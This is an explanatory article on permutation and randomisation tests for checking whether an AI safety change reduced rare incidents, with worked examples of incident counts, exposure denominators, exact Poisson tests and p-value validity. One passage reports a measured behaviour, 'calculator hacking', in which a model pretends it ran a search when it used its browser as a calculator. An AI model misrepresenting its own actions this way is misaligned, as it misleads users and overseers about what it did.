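# Randomisation tests for whether a safety change reduced rare AI incidents

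## What does it mean to test whether a safety change reduced rare incidents?

Randomisation tests and permutation tests are statistical methods for judging whether chance alone could explain a difference between two groups of observations. An AI developer can use them after a safety change, meaning any modification to a deployed system intended to make it safer, such as a new filter or a retrained model. The incidents that the change is meant to prevent are often already rare, so the evidence that it worked consists of only a few events.

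Suppose an AI service has ten serious incidents in the eight weeks before a new safeguard and one in the four weeks after it. The average falls by 80%, from 1.25 incidents a week to 0.25. Rare events arrive unevenly, so a quiet month can follow two bad ones by chance. Testing the safeguard's effect means first checking whether chance alone could plausibly have produced this pattern. Even if chance is a poor explanation, the safeguard may not be the cause, since a new model or a shift in traffic in the same week could also have cut the count.

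### Counts, rates and denominators

An incident is an event that meets a severity definition the developer fixed before examining the data. Someone who defines "serious" after seeing which events fell in which weeks can unintentionally exclude inconvenient ones. Exposure is the number of opportunities for an incident, such as conversations, agent runs or miles, and the incident rate is incidents divided by exposure. The comparison periods are the units of time, here weeks, labelled "before" or "after". The rate ratio, θ, is the incident rate with the safety change divided by the rate without it, so 1 means no effect.

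If the service handles a million conversations every week, the rate falls from 1.25 incidents per million conversations to 0.25, and the estimate of θ is 0.2. If traffic had halved when the safeguard arrived, perhaps because users disliked it, the same eleven incidents would give an estimate of 0.4, because the single later incident would have come from two million conversations instead of four. If traffic had doubled, the same incidents would also give a different estimate, 0.1.

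This problem is worse in public data on AI harms, because the exposure is often unknown. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls it the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field. If reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. The count is only the numerator of a rate, and without a denominator we cannot tell these explanations apart, though they call for very different policies.

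Santoro gives driverless cars as an example of a field that largely avoids this difficulty. Companies record the miles their cars drive and regulators require crash reports, so anyone with both figures can compare crashes per million miles across companies and years. Deepfakes, which are synthetic images, audio or video that pass for real, have no agreed denominator. It might be the number of synthetic files, of people who see them, or of settings in which one could do harm, and no registry counts any of these.

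Santoro met the problem while advising a project by Abraham, Chen and colleagues, who tried to work with both kinds of data in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). For driverless cars, they divided incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on media reports, by the autonomous miles that companies report to California. The raw count stayed flat while the rate per mile fell slightly, but the decline could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.274). The mileage data was also incomplete, covering only December 2020 to November 2024. For deepfakes, they fell back on the number of "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake tools, with older stars counting for less, which tracks the tools' popularity rather than the number of fakes.

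A company studying its own service is much better placed, because it has logs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI and could report misbehaviour as a rate. For example, "calculator hacking" occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 with GPT-5.4. In this behaviour, the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Their denominator is also incomplete, because it leaves out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only the remaining traffic.

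Logs also don't determine which unit to count incidents against. Santoro shows this for medical AI, where the denominator could be every model output, every clinical decision the model informed, or every patient encounter in which it was active, and each choice gives a different rate for the same harms. The same problem arises with AI agents, since one run can contain hundreds of calls to outside tools. If a safeguard makes the agent check its work more often, the number of calls goes up, and incidents per call can fall even if incidents per run don't change. The developer should therefore choose the unit, like the severity definition, before looking at the results.

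### The null hypothesis, the p-value and power

The null hypothesis is that the safety change had no effect. The p-value is how often a result at least as extreme as the observed one would appear if that were true. A p-value of 0.03 means that a fall at least this large would occur in 3% of cases if the safety change had no effect. People often misread it as a 3% chance that the safety change had no effect. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to common misreadings of this sort.

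Which results count as "at least as extreme" depends on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. A one-sided test counts only results that favour the expected effect, here a fall in incidents, while a two-sided test also counts large rises. This choice can determine whether a result is statistically significant. In *Notes on Non-Parametric Statistical Inference*, Pitman gives an example with 14 measurements, 11 positive and 3 negative, where either sign is equally likely under the null hypothesis. The p-value is below 0.05 in the one-sided test and above it in the two-sided test. For a safeguard, the one-sided test usually fits the question, provided the developer chose it in advance, but it cannot detect whether the safeguard made things worse.

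Power is the probability that the test detects a reduction of a given size, and it is often low when incidents are rare. If a safeguard halved a rate of 1.25 incidents a week, the average over four weeks would fall from five to 2.5. But if incidents arrive independently, there would still be about a one in nine chance of five or more in the first four weeks, which would make the safeguard look ineffective or harmful. A large p-value is therefore weak evidence that a change failed.

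### Why averages and normal approximations fail

When incidents are rare enough, most periods contain none. Abraham and colleagues counted 75 driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database over 128 months, and 57% of the months had no incident at all. The average is about 0.6 a month, and one bad month can shift it noticeably. AI services can have the same problem despite their heavy traffic. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a sample of 1 million. The chance is a little under one in ten, so a service with a million conversations a week would go most weeks without seeing the failure, whether or not the safeguard worked.

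The standard way to put error bars on an average relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. A few weeks of data on rare incidents provide too few observations for this to work well. For one incident in four weeks, the usual formula gives a 95% interval for the weekly rate of −0.24 to 0.74, even though a rate can't be negative. With no incidents, the interval would have zero width, wrongly implying that the true rate was certainly zero.

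Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, documented both faults in scores from small tests of language models. They also ran simulations in which they knew the true value. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained that value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Serious incidents usually provide far fewer than 100 observations. According to *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023), a paper from the driverless-car company Waymo, the classes of event that matter most in practice have fewer than five to ten events each.

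A normal approximation can change the conclusion. Suppose there were ten incidents in the eight weeks before a safeguard was added and one in the four weeks after. A standard normal test of the difference in rates gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.016, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) explains the idea behind an exact calculation, which treats the total number of events as fixed and uses only how they split between the two periods. If the safeguard did nothing and traffic was steady, each of the eleven incidents had a one-in-three chance of falling in the last four of the twelve weeks. The probability that at most one of them did so is 0.075, which is above the threshold.

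The same calculation shows how much hangs on the denominator:

| Weekly traffic after the safeguard | Estimated rate ratio | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Half the earlier level | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Unchanged | 0.2 | 0.075 |
| Double the earlier level | 0.1 | 0.006 |

This exact method assumes that incidents arrive independently and at a steady underlying rate, but in AI services the rate may well vary. Williams and colleagues compared misbehaviour rates over time and found that the typical variation within a single deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions complicate that comparison. If incidents cluster, for example because a new way of tricking the model spreads for a week, large falls happen by chance more often than the calculation assumes, and the figure of 0.075 is too small.

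### Relabelling

Relabelling doesn't need a formula for how incidents arrive. Pitman explains it with an experiment of Charles Darwin's, which the statistician Ronald Fisher had reanalysed. Darwin grew 15 pairs of maize plants, one of each pair from a self-fertilised parent and one from a cross-fertilised parent, and compared their heights. If parentage makes no difference to growth, the plants would have reached the same heights whichever one was labelled "crossed" and whichever "selfed", so swapping the labels in a pair only reverses the sign of that pair's difference. There are 2 to the power of 15, or 32,768, ways to assign the labels, and an analyst can work out the result for each. In Darwin's data the crossed plant was taller in 13 of the 15 pairs, and only 0.74% of the possible labellings give a split at least that lopsided in either direction.

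Pitman compares the procedure to a criminal trial in which the statistician is accused of attaching irrelevant labels to things and presenting the result as a discovery. The null hypothesis is that the statistician is guilty. To test it, one repeats the analysis with the labels reassigned and everything else unchanged.

An analyst can apply the same test to an AI service, with weeks in place of plants. The test needs the sharp null hypothesis, under which the safeguard changed no week's outcome, so a week with two incidents would have had two with or without it. The analyst keeps the twelve weekly counts fixed and moves the "after" label to every possible set of four weeks. The p-value is the share of these labellings that show a fall at least as large as the real one. Because the p-value comes from the observed counts, the method suits small samples. *Permutation tests for experimental data*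 contrasts this method with the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement and usually has good properties only in large samples.

Fisher set out the idea in 1935 with the example of a colleague who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. According to *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024), he prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and presented them in random order. There are 70 ways to divide eight cups into two groups of four, so someone who was only guessing would sort them all correctly with probability 1/70, or about 0.014. Pitman and Bernard Welch extended the approach in 1937. Historians still dispute how much of the credit belongs to Fisher.

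Randomisation tests and permutation tests often use the same arithmetic but are justified differently. A randomisation test relies on a known random assignment. Fisher had shuffled the cups, so he knew that every order was equally likely. A permutation test relies on exchangeability, the assumption that rearranging the periods leaves the joint probability distribution of their outcomes unchanged. A developer who switches on a safeguard in week nine because it was ready that week has not randomised anything, so they can run only a permutation test. Many writers use the two names interchangeably, as *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) complains, which hides the exchangeability assumption.

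A hospital trial in Melbourne shows how much the assumption can matter. Six wards lost their weekend physiotherapy and similar services one after another, in an order drawn at random, and the researchers measured how long patients stayed. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, reanalysed the data. When they reshuffled the order of the wards, which the trial had randomised, the simple difference in average stay had a p-value of 0.083. When they reshuffled the months in which patients arrived, the p-value was zero to four decimal places. Adjusting for differences between wards lowered the first p-value to 0.004, so the effect may well be real. But the second p-value assumes that the month of admission made no other difference to a patient's stay, which is doubtful if some illnesses are seasonal. A developer who relabels the weeks around an ordinary software launch is also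 reshuffling dates, and has to defend the same assumption.

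## How is the test computed, step by step?

The relabelling test has five steps:

1. Fix the severity definition, the length of each comparison period and the dates on which the study begins and ends, without looking at the outcomes.
2. Choose a statistic, which is one number that measures how far incidents fell.
3. List the allowed relabellings, meaning all the ways in which the "before" and "after" labels could have fallen on the periods.
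4. Recompute the statistic under each relabelling.
5. Report the share of relabellings, counting the real one, that give a fall at least as large as the observed fall. This share is the p-value.

The main assumption is in the list of relabellings, because the analyst treats each one on it as no less likely than what actually happened. Cattaneo, Díaz and Titiunik (2025) had to choose such a list in *Randomization Inference for Before-and-After Studies with Multiple Units*, which studies a legal reform in Uruguay. On 1 November 2017 the reform moved criminal investigations from judges to prosecutors everywhere at once. The study uses daily police reports from each of Montevideo's 62 neighbourhoods. In one version of the test, any neighbourhood can swap its days before the reform with its days after it, which allows 2 to the power of 62 relabellings. In another, the days stay in order and each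 neighbourhood's start date moves. The study found about 25 more reports a day in the first week, a rise of 8%, and the p-value with swapping was at most 0.02.

A developer with a single service has no neighbourhoods to swap, so the simplest list contains every way to choose the "after" weeks. A shorter list is sometimes easier to defend.

### Twelve weeks of incidents

Suppose the service with eleven serious incidents has the same traffic every week, and the safeguard arrives at the start of week 9:

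| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | before | before | before | before | before | before | before | before | after | after | after | after |
| Incidents | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The test statistic is the number of incidents in the four "after" weeks. Its observed value is 1, and smaller values mean a larger fall. There are 495 ways to choose four of the twelve weeks, and the test counts how many of these selections contain at most one incident.

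Five of the twelve weeks had no incidents, four had one, two had two, and one had three. To get a total of zero, all four chosen weeks must come from the five empty ones, which allows 5 choices. To get a total of one, the analyst picks three of the five empty weeks (10 ways) and one of the four single-incident weeks (4 ways), which allows 40 choices. The p-value is therefore 45/495, or 0.091. The same kind of counting gives the whole distribution:

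| Incidents in the chosen four weeks | Number of relabellings | Share with this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.253 |
| 3 | 110 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 111 | 0.699 |
| 5 | 78 | 0.857 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.958 |
| 7 | 17 | 0.992 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.000 |

The weekly rate fell by 80%, but a fall at least that large occurs in exactly one in eleven relabellings, which most people would not consider strong evidence.

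### Choosing the statistic

With equal traffic, the later count, the difference between the two weekly averages and the rate ratio all give the same p-value. The total is always eleven, so a smaller later count always means a larger difference and a smaller ratio. All three therefore put the 495 relabellings in the same order.

A different statistic could give a different p-value. For example, an analyst might count only the weeks with any incident, so that one bad week can't dominate the result. Six of the eight earlier weeks had an incident, compared with one of the four later weeks. Of the 495 possible choices of four weeks, 75 include at most one week with an incident, so the p-value is 0.15. It is larger because this statistic ignores the number of incidents in each week, giving week 4, which had three, no more weight than week 3. Either statistic is legitimate if the developer chooses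 it in advance. A developer who tries several and reports the smallest p-value will get false alarms more often than that p-value implies.

Developers may also want serious harm to count for more. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, note that the statistic can in principle be anything designed to detect a difference between the groups, so a severity score can replace the count. Suppose the one later incident scored 5 for severity and the other ten scored 1 each. The average weekly score is then 1.25 both before and after the safeguard, and the p-value rises to 0.59. If the severe incident had instead been one of the three in week 4, the average score would have fallen by 86%, but the p-value would have stayed at 0.091, because the same 45 relabellings would be the only ones with a score of at most 1. With so few incidents, one judgement about severity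 can decide the result, which is a good reason to fix the weights before looking at the data.

### The exact test for two Poisson rates

The exact calculation that gave 0.075 for the same eleven incidents ignores which week each fell in. J. Przyborowski and H. Wilenski published it in 1940, and *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) contains their example. A buyer of clover seed wants to know whether a sack contains more dodder, a weed, than the seller's sample suggested. The seller's 100 grams contained no dodder seeds and the buyer's 100 grams contained three. If the two samples came from equally clean seed, each dodder seed was equally likely to be in either, so all three would be in the buyer's sample one time in eight. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.25.

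The general version assumes that the number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when they happen independently at a constant rate. Let λ be the incident rate before the safety change and θλ the rate after it, and let t₀ and t₁ be the exposure before and after. The incident counts before and after the change then have Poisson distributions with means λt₀ and θλt₁, and their total has a Poisson distribution with mean λt₀ + θλt₁.

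The analyst now takes the total, n, as given and asks how likely it is that exactly j of the n incidents came after the change. This is the probability of j later incidents, times the probability of n − j earlier ones, divided by the probability of n in all. The exponential terms cancel, and so does λ, leaving a binomial distribution:

P(j later incidents, given n in total) = [n! / (j! (n − j)!)] × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j), where q = θt₁ / (θt₁ + t₀)

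Because λ cancels, the test doesn't require the true underlying rate, which nobody knows. Under the null hypothesis θ is 1, so q is the later weeks' share of the exposure, here 4/12 or one third. The p-value is the probability that at most one of the eleven incidents falls in the later weeks, which is (2/3)^11 + 11 × (1/3) × (2/3)^10, or 0.0116 + 0.0636, about 0.075. Statisticians call this the conditional test because it conditions on the total number of incidents.

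The same formula can test values of θ other than 1. The values that a two-sided test at the 5% level does not reject form a 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio. In this example, the interval runs from about 0.005 to 1.4, so the data are compatible with a safeguard that prevented nearly all the incidents and with one that made them 40% more frequent.

Krishnamoorthy and Thomson argue that the conditional test is too cautious, because its false alarm rate was below the nominal level in every case they computed. Their alternative, the E-test, lets the total vary. It estimates a common rate from all the data, here 11 incidents in 12 weeks, and uses that rate to add up the probabilities of all pairs of counts with a standardised difference at least as large as the observed one. For the clover seed, it lowers the two-sided p-value from 0.25 to 0.088. For the AI service, it gives a one-sided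 p-value of about 0.043, below the usual 0.05 threshold, compared with 0.075 from the conditional test. The E-test's false alarm rate exceeded its nominal level only negligibly in their calculations, so it's a respectable choice, but a developer who switches to it only after seeing the 0.075 is picking the test for its result.

*Bayesian index of superiority and the p-value of the conditional test* (Doi, 2016) shows how the p-value relates to the probability that the incident rate fell. The p-value is not itself the probability that the safeguard did nothing. With a standard "non-informative" prior, ten incidents before the safeguard and one after give a 98.3% probability that the rate fell. With two incidents after, the probability would be 92.5%, which is exactly 1 minus 0.075, the p-value for the original data. One minus the p-value therefore matches the Bayesian probability for data with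 one extra later incident, which is another sign that the conditional test is cautious. The 98.3% shouldn't be taken too literally, because this prior puts a great deal of weight on rates close to zero. Someone who began with doubts about the safeguard would arrive at a lower figure.

### Relabelling incidents and relabelling weeks

The conditional test in effect relabels each incident separately, so it is unreliable when incidents cluster. Relabelling whole weeks keeps week 4's three incidents together, so it doesn't matter whether they had one cause or three.

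*Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* describes how failures also cluster in Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where several customers' virtual machines run on one physical machine and all go down when it fails. If each cause in the AI example had produced two incidents, there would have been 20 before the safeguard and 2 after it. The evidence would be no stronger, because the number of independent causes would be the same, but the conditional test's p-value would fall from 0.075 to 0.009. The p-value from relabelling weeks would stay at 0.091, since doubling every week's count leaves the relabellings in the same order.

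When incidents cluster, the conditional test's p-value of 0.009 is wrong at face value, even if every cause produces the same number of events. The Microsoft paper shows that in this case the trade-off between false alarms and missed effects is the same as for independent events. However, that trade-off describes what the test could achieve at a suitable threshold, and clustering changes the threshold. To find which p-value now corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate, the developer would need to know how the incidents cluster.

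Larger clusters widen the difference between the two tests' p-values. If the ten earlier incidents had come in two bad weeks of five each, the conditional test would still give 0.075, because it uses only the totals. Relabelling weeks would give 0.42, because 210 of the 495 relabellings leave both bad weeks out of the four weeks labelled as having the safeguard. The second answer seems more sensible, since the whole case for the safeguard would be that neither of two bad weeks fell in the last four. Clusters that spill over from one week into the next are a problem for both tests.

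### Weeks with unequal traffic

Real services rarely have equal traffic every week, so an analyst can't just relabel raw counts. The conditional test accounts for unequal traffic through q. If weekly traffic had halved when the safeguard arrived, q would be one fifth instead of one third.

A test that relabels weeks can adjust for unequal exposure by dividing each week's incidents by its exposure and relabelling the resulting rates. All weeks then have the same expected rate under the null hypothesis, but how widely the rates vary still differs between busy and quiet weeks.

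Suppose, as an extreme case, that the safeguard does nothing and the true rate is one incident per million conversations throughout. The eight earlier weeks have 4 million conversations each, then most users leave, and the four later weeks have 250,000 each. An earlier week will nearly always have some incidents, usually at a rate around one per million. A later week will have no incidents 78% of the time, and otherwise its rate will be at least four per million. Because the later weeks total only a million conversations, all four will be free of incidents 37% of the time. Their rates are then the lowest possible, and relabelling almost always gives a p-value of 0.03 or less. A test that should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time would therefore do so about 37% of the time. The conditional test handles this case correctly, giving a p-value of 0.37 for 32 earlier incidents and none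 later.

*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) gives the general rule that permutation isn't appropriate when the groups have different population variances under the null hypothesis. A difference in the sample variances doesn't rule out permutation, since it can arise by chance or because the treatment worked.

A more elaborate remedy is to relabel residuals, which are the weekly counts minus the counts a fitted model predicts. *The permuted score test for robust differential expression analysis* (2025), a paper about gene activity, describes a version for counts. The analyst first fits a negative binomial regression, which allows counts to vary more than a Poisson distribution does. For AI incidents, the model could predict each week's count from its traffic and perhaps its mix of users. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, relabelling the residuals had about the same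 power as ordinary negative binomial regression. But twelve weeks are far too few to fit such a model well, and residuals vary more in busy weeks. A week with an expected count of 0.25 usually has a residual of −0.25, while a week with an expected count of 4 can easily be off by two or three incidents in either direction.

One can also divide the difference in rates by its standard error, which often corrects for unequal variances in large samples. *A studentized permutation test for three-arm trials in the 'gold standard' design* (2016) tried this in simulations based on lesion counts from multiple sclerosis trials. The test's false alarm rate stayed at the nominal level when the counts followed a Poisson distribution. When the counts varied more than a Poisson distribution predicts and the reference group's rate was low, the test produced too many false alarms, though fewer than the standard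 alternatives. A developer studying rare incidents should expect both low rates and clustered counts.

Often the easiest solution is to define the comparison periods by exposure from the start, for example one period per million conversations. Each period then has the same number of opportunities for an incident, but the periods differ in calendar length, which matters if incidents depend on the time of the week.

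### Ties and mid-p values

Rare incidents produce many ties. Of the 45 relabellings counted in the p-value of 0.091, 40 have exactly one later incident, including the real labelling. The other 39 are ties, and they count because the p-value covers results at least as extreme as the observed one. An analyst who left them out would report 6/495, or 0.012, and would raise false alarms far more often than that figure implies.

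Counting ties makes the test conservative. With these weekly counts, no p-value lies between 0.010 and 0.091, so a developer who requires a p-value below 0.05 would need zero incidents in the later weeks. If the safeguard did nothing, only 1% of relabellings would give that result, so the nominal 5% test has a false positive rate of 1%. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) notes that permutation tests on discrete data are often conservative for this reason.

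The classical way to recover the missing 4% is to decide the tied case with a random number. In the example, the analyst would always reject the null hypothesis after zero later incidents and reject it with probability 0.49 after one. This makes the false alarm rate exactly 5%, but two analysts with the same data could reach opposite conclusions by chance. *Test statistics and p-values* (2017) quotes the statistician Henry Lancaster, who thought such randomisation could be "embarrassing to the statistician" and in 1961 proposed the mid-p value instead.

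The mid-p value counts only half of the ties. In the example it is (5 + 20)/495, or 0.051, and for the conditional test it is 0.043. According to *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests* (2011), a test based on mid-p values should have a false alarm rate closer to the nominal level, but the rate can exceed that level, which cannot happen with an ordinary p-value. A mid-p value is reasonable for a developer's internal decisions, but the ordinary p-value is better for convincing a sceptical regulator.

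A second statistic, such as severity, can also break the ties. Four weeks had exactly one incident, and those four incidents probably differed in severity. Suppose the developer decided beforehand to break ties by severity, and the incident in week 10 was the mildest of the four. The relabellings at least as extreme as the real result are then the 5 with no later incidents and the 10 whose only later incident is the one from week 10, so the p-value is 15/495, or 0.030. If the incident in week 10 was the most severe of the four, the p-value stays at 0.091.

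Ties can even be broken arbitrarily, as *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values* (2026) shows with five yes-or-no outcomes. There are five orders in which exactly four outcomes are "yes". The usual randomised test draws a random number for any of these orders, while the paper's version does so for only one. Both tests have a false alarm rate of 10% and a power of 51%.

### Sampling the relabellings

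A computer can list 495 relabellings instantly. A year of data with 26 weeks before a change and 26 after it has about 500 trillion, so analysts usually draw a random sample. Suppose they draw B relabellings and find that b of them show a fall at least as large as the real one. The natural estimate of the p-value is b/B, and many textbooks recommend it. Phipson and Smyth show that it isn't a valid p-value, and that the analyst should use

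p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

The extra 1 stands for the real labelling. If the safeguard did nothing, the real labelling is no different from the random ones, so its fall is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1. Leaving ties aside, the chance that at most b of the random relabellings show a larger fall is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1). If the p-value were calculated as b/B instead, an analyst who draws 20 relabellings would report 0.05 or less whenever b is 0 or 1. This happens by chance 2 times in 21 (9.5%), almost double the nominal 5%. With 1,000 relabellings, the false alarm rate is 5.1%, which hardly matters for a single test.

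The correction matters more when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth were writing for geneticists, who may test 30,000 genes at once with 1,000 relabellings each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 of them will have a b of 0 and an estimated p-value of zero. Adjusting for multiple testing can't fix this, because a p-value of zero passes any threshold. A developer who tests one safeguard against hundreds of incident categories would face a smaller version of the same problem. Cattaneo and colleagues used the uncorrected share, but with their 10,000 simulated assignments the correction would change a p-value by at most 0.0001.

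The corrected formula slightly overstates the p-value when the random draws can repeat one another or the real labelling. Two groups of five have 252 possible relabellings. With 100 random draws and b = 0, the formula gives 0.0099, while the exact p-value is 0.0080. Phipson and Smyth offer software that computes the exact value, though the difference is negligible when there are many more possible relabellings than draws.

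The corrected p-value is valid even with few random relabellings, but it varies more from run to run. In the twelve-week example, the p-value would usually fall between 0.07 and 0.11 with 999 relabellings, and between 0.085 and 0.097 with 9,999. The developer should therefore choose the number of relabellings and the random seed in advance, and not rerun the test until it gives a better result.

Hemerik and Goeman found a gap in Phipson and Smyth's proof. The proof treats the random relabellings as new data sets drawn from the null distribution, but they all rearrange the same observed data. The formula is still correct if the list of relabellings from which the analyst draws forms a mathematical group. This means that the list includes the real labelling, that applying any two relabellings in turn gives one that is also on the list, and that the reverse of every relabelling is on the list.

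Some researchers have broken this rule by using only "balanced" relabellings. With six weeks before a change and six after it, a balanced relabelling takes three of its "after" weeks from each original period, so that a real effect cancels out of the comparison. But the real labelling isn't balanced, so it doesn't belong to the set it is compared with, and Hemerik and Goeman warn that such tests raise too many false alarms. An analyst who leaves out some relabellings must therefore check that the rest still form a group.

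## When is the p-value valid?

A p-value is valid if, when the safety change had no effect, the chance of getting a p-value of α or less is at most α for every threshold α. For example, a p-value of 0.05 or less must occur at most 5% of the time. Relabelling the weeks in the twelve-week example gave a p-value of 0.091. Its validity depends on how the service behaves from week to week and why the safeguard was introduced in week 9, but the calculation doesn't include either.

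### The proof

Let X stand for the observed outcomes, here the twelve weekly counts in order. Let T be a statistic for which larger values mean a larger fall, and suppose there are M allowed relabellings. Each relabelling g turns the data into gX and the statistic into T(gX). The p-value is

p(X) = (number of relabellings g with T(gX) ≥ T(X)) / M

The proof takes three steps:

1. List the M values of T(gX) and give each value its own p-value, which is the share of the list that is at least as large. At most a share α of the list can have a p-value of α or less. To see this, take the smallest value that does. All the others that do are at least as large as it, and at most αM values in the whole list are that large.
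2. If the relabellings form a group, an analyst who starts from gX instead of X gets the same list in a different order. The p-value computed from gX is therefore the one that T(gX) already has in the original list.
3. Under the null hypothesis, gX has the same probability distribution as X. The chance that p(X) is α or less therefore equals the chance that p(gX) is α or less, for every g, and so equals the average of these M chances. That average is the expected share of the list with a p-value of α or less, which is at most α.

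Wassily Hoeffding published this result in 1952. The main condition is that relabelling leaves the distribution of the data unchanged under the null, which Ritzwoller and colleagues call the "randomization hypothesis". The proof works for any test statistic and any number of weeks.

In the twelve-week example, the group consists of all 479,001,600 ways to reorder the weeks. Each of the 495 labellings corresponds to 967,680 of these orders, so counting labellings gives the same p-value as counting orders.

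### Which relabellings are allowed

*Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four observations in which the p-value is invalid because the permutations used do not form a group. The observations come from the same distribution, so the null hypothesis is true, and the statistic is the sum of the first two. The test uses three permutations: leave the data alone, swap the first observation with the third and the second with the fourth, or swap the first with the fourth and the second with the third. Both swaps move the last two observations to the front. If the first two observations have the larger sum, the original order gives a larger statistic than either swap, and the p-value is 1/3. This happens half the time, but a valid p-value would be that small at most a third of the time.

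Doing one swap after the other exchanges the first observation with the second and the third with the fourth. The list lacks this rearrangement, and adding it completes a group of four. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/2, and it occurs half the time, as it should.

An analyst who wants to keep an incomplete list can correct the test by picking one relabelling from the list at random, undoing it on the data, and then applying every relabelling on the list to the result. In the example, a p-value of 1/3 then occurs only one time in six. However, two analysts with the same data can get different p-values because they may pick different relabellings. Averaging the p-value over all possible picks removes the disagreement, but Ramdas and colleagues then guarantee only that a p-value of α or less occurs with probability at most 2α.

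The permutations need not form a group if someone really assigned the labels at random. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea and differences between permutation tests*, explain why with Fisher's eight cups. Once the lady has named four cups, her answer is fixed, and the true order is equally likely to be any of the 70 possible orders. At most a fraction α of those orders match her answer closely enough to give a p-value of α or less. This holds even if she favours certain patterns, because Fisher shuffled the cups.

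Suppose the developer had drawn the safeguard's start week at random from weeks 5 to 10, and the draw had given week 9. Under the sharp null hypothesis, the twelve weekly counts would have been the same with any start week, so the analyst can compute the fall in the weekly average for all six possible start weeks. The fall is 1.0 for week 9 and at most 0.89 for the others, which gives a p-value of 1/6, or 0.17. The labellings don't need to form a group, and these six don't, but they must be the ones the draw could have produced, weighted by their probabilities. It would therefore be invalid to compare the result with all 495 ways to choose four of the twelve weeks.

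### Random assignment and exchangeable weeks

The p-value can be valid because of how the developer assigned the safeguard or because of how the outcomes are distributed. Zhang and Zhao distinguish the natural randomness in the outcomes from the randomness that an experimenter introduces, for example by drawing balls from an urn. A randomisation test holds the natural randomness fixed and uses only the experimenter's, so it needs no model of the outcomes.

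*Randomization Inference When N Equals One* (Liang and Recht, 2023) studies experiments on a single unit that switches between treatment and control at random times. The background can drift or follow a systematic pattern, provided it doesn't depend on the random draws. This matters for a service that changes all the time. For example, a week with a surge of hostile users has a worse background, but it was equally likely to be assigned to treatment or control. Effects that last into later periods complicate the paper's estimates of effect size, but they don't invalidate a test of the sharp null, because under that null the safeguard has no effect to carry over.

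If nobody drew the date at random, the p-value depends on exchangeability, which is an assumption about the world. Suppose a safeguard that does nothing arrives in the last of three weeks, and exactly one of the weeks has an incident. The table shows the probability of each such outcome when weeks are independent:

| Week with the only incident | Chance is 0.2 every week | Chance falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 | Chance is 0.3, 0.3, then 0.1 |
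|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0.128 | 0.216 | 0.189 |
| Week 2 | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.189 |
| Week 3 | 0.128 | 0.056 | 0.049 |

If the chance of an incident is the same every week, every order is equally likely. The same is true whenever weeks are independent and identically distributed, because the probability of a sequence is then a product of the same factors in any order. If the chance falls over time, either gradually or in a step, the incident is more likely to come early, and it is wrong to treat all three orders as equally likely.

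The error can be large. In the twelve-week example, suppose the expected number of incidents declines steadily from 1.5 in week 1 to 0.4 in week 12 for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. If there are eleven independent incidents in all, the chance that at most one occurs in the last four weeks is 34%, compared with 7.5% under a constant rate. If the rate instead halves at week 9 because a new model arrived that week, the chance is 32%. The test's false alarm rate then equals its power to detect a halving caused by the safeguard, because both causes have the same effect on the weekly counts.

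Exchangeable weeks don't have to be independent. If a service has an unknown but constant level of risk, one bad week is evidence that the others will be bad too, yet every order of the same weeks is equally likely. But dependence between neighbouring weeks can make them non-exchangeable, even when each week has the same distribution on its own. Suppose half of all weeks are bad in the long run, and each week has an 80% chance of matching the one before. The sequence bad, bad, good, good then has a probability of 0.064, while the same weeks in the order bad, good, bad, good have a probability of 0.004.

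The choice of launch date can also break exchangeability. Suppose each week independently has a 20% chance of an incident, and the developer launches the safeguard right after a week with an incident. The last week before the launch always has an incident, while the first week after has one 20% of the time, so comparing the two weeks shows an average fall of 80% even if the safeguard does nothing. Safety changes often follow incidents, so a developer should record why it chose the launch date.

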